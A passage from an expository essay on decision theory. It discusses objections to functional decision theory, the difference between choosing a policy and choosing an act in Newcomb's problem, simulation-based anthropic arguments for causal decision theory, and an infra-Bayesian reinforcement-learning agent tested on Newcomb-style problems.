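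The other objection is that the theory requires supposing impossible things. If a mathematical function has a certain output, it can't have a different one, just as 2 + 2 can't be 5. Levinstein and Soares admit that a full statement of their theory needs an account of what would follow if such impossibilities were true.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example of this kind of supposition going badly wrong. A program chooses between a $5 and a $10 bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would lead to. In one natural design, it proves that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, and so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program does not take the $10, which makes "it takes the $10" false, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything.

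Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks this difficulty is less serious for most people. Someone who doesn't know which function describes her choices can take "my decision function" to mean whichever one she turns out to have, and it is possible that she has a different one. The problem remains for an agent who is certain of her own function, as a program with access to its source code might be. Kocurek argues that existing theories of impossible suppositions may solve it. Schwarz, who refereed an earlier paper on the theory, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks the account is wrong. Kocurek reports one of Schwarz's worries, that supposing an impossibility may break the rules of probability.

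### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

A causal decision theorist can agree that one-boxing is the better policy and still take both boxes, because choosing a policy and choosing an act are different decisions. If the agent can bind herself to a policy before the predictor examines her, her policy causes the prediction. By the causal formula, each policy then has value V(p), and she should bind herself to taking one box. Once the prediction has been made, no policy she adopts can change it, and by the same formula she should take both.

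Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the timing of a commitment matters. If the predictor relies on the agent's genes, a commitment made at any time after her birth is too late to causally affect the prediction. She would have to imagine choosing her own genes to have a causal reason for the one-boxing policy.

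This explains why both standards can seem right. A company that writes a car's software before other drivers learn how it behaves influences what they expect, so it should choose the optimal policy. A person standing in front of two boxes does not influence the prediction. But the reply has a drawback. Suppose she adopts the one-boxing policy in advance but remains free to reconsider. If she follows the causal formula when the time comes, she will take both boxes, and an accurate predictor will have foreseen that. She needs a way to bind herself to the policy, and would be willing to pay for one, while an agent who simply follows the optimal policy does not need one.

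### Being in the predictor's simulation

Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could have a causal reason for the optimal policy even at the moment of choice. Perhaps the predictor foresees her choice by running a simulation of her. She can't tell from the inside whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. With a probability of one half for each, taking one box is better by

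0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

The argument extends to predictors who make mistakes. A predictor with accuracy 0.75 might toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. To find the probability that the agent is the simulation, Cooper and colleagues use *generalised thirding*, which gives each position a probability equal to its share of the expected number of positions she occupies. The three positions here (real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails) are equally probable. Taking one box is then better by about $333,000.

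If the predictor depends on the agent in a more complicated way, reproducing that dependence may take many simulations. Cooper and colleagues therefore generalise the rule so that it requires no actual simulations, only the rate at which the predictor's behaviour changes as the agent's policy changes. They prove that, under the generalised rule, causal decision theory always permits the optimal policy.

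The optimal policy need not be the only permitted one. A policy is permitted exactly when a small shift towards any other option would not raise V to first order. In the coordination game above, the permitted policies include always choosing Low and even the mixture that is the worst policy of all. In one of the paper's examples, a woman plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who wakes twice without remembering the first time. The permitted policies are never to cooperate, to cooperate with probability about 0.36, and to cooperate with probability about 0.88. Only the last is optimal, and the second is the worst possible.

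The proof also requires the predictor's behaviour to change smoothly with the policy, and whatever depends on the policy to randomise independently each time it acts. If the predictor's behaviour changes continuously but not smoothly, a weaker result holds, in which the agent approaches the optimal policy through better and better approximations. If the behaviour can jump suddenly, there is a problem whose only optimal policy is not causally permissible under any theory that takes seriously the possibility of being an exact copy and gives no probability to positions that never arise. Cooper and colleagues add that their version of causal decision theory works poorly when agents cannot randomise, which is the case Weirich's theory addresses.

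There are two further doubts about the argument. First, a predictor who reads genes need not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway, because it matches her behaviour, but this is a much stranger belief than suspecting that she is a simulation. Second, the argument assumes that a simulated agent would care about the real agent's money. A simulated agent who cared only about what she would receive would have no reason to fill a box for someone else.

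### An infra-Bayesian agent

A program can also reach the optimal policy if its designers have it evaluate policies instead of acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents who cannot assign probabilities to all the possibilities they face. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses without weighting them by probability, calculates each policy's expected payoff under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest result.

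Aryal and colleagues tested the program on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor read the program's policy and predicted one-boxing with the probability given by the formula above. They varied the predictor's accuracy, r, from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. With these payoffs, one-boxing is optimal if 10(2r − 1) exceeds 1, or r exceeds 0.55. The program took both boxes below that threshold and one box above it, and it earned the optimal reward throughout. They report that the same approach finds the optimal policy in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

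They conclude that the program chooses correctly and "for the correct reason", whereas causal decision theory takes both boxes and evidential decision theory takes one without accounting for the causal structure. The experiment cannot support a conclusion this strong, because the designers gave the program the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy. They acknowledge that it had nothing to learn in this test. It also faced none of the uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism is designed to handle. It calculated V for each policy in a list and picked the highest, which any program with the same information could do by ordinary expected utility.

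Its success and the failure of Bell and colleagues' learners therefore have a common explanation. Their learners assign values to acts, and an act's value under the current policy doesn't reflect how changing the policy would change the prediction. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to policies directly, and such learners usually end up with the best policy among those they consider. A causal decision theorist can accept all these results, because each program faces a predictor that responds to the policy it has adopted.
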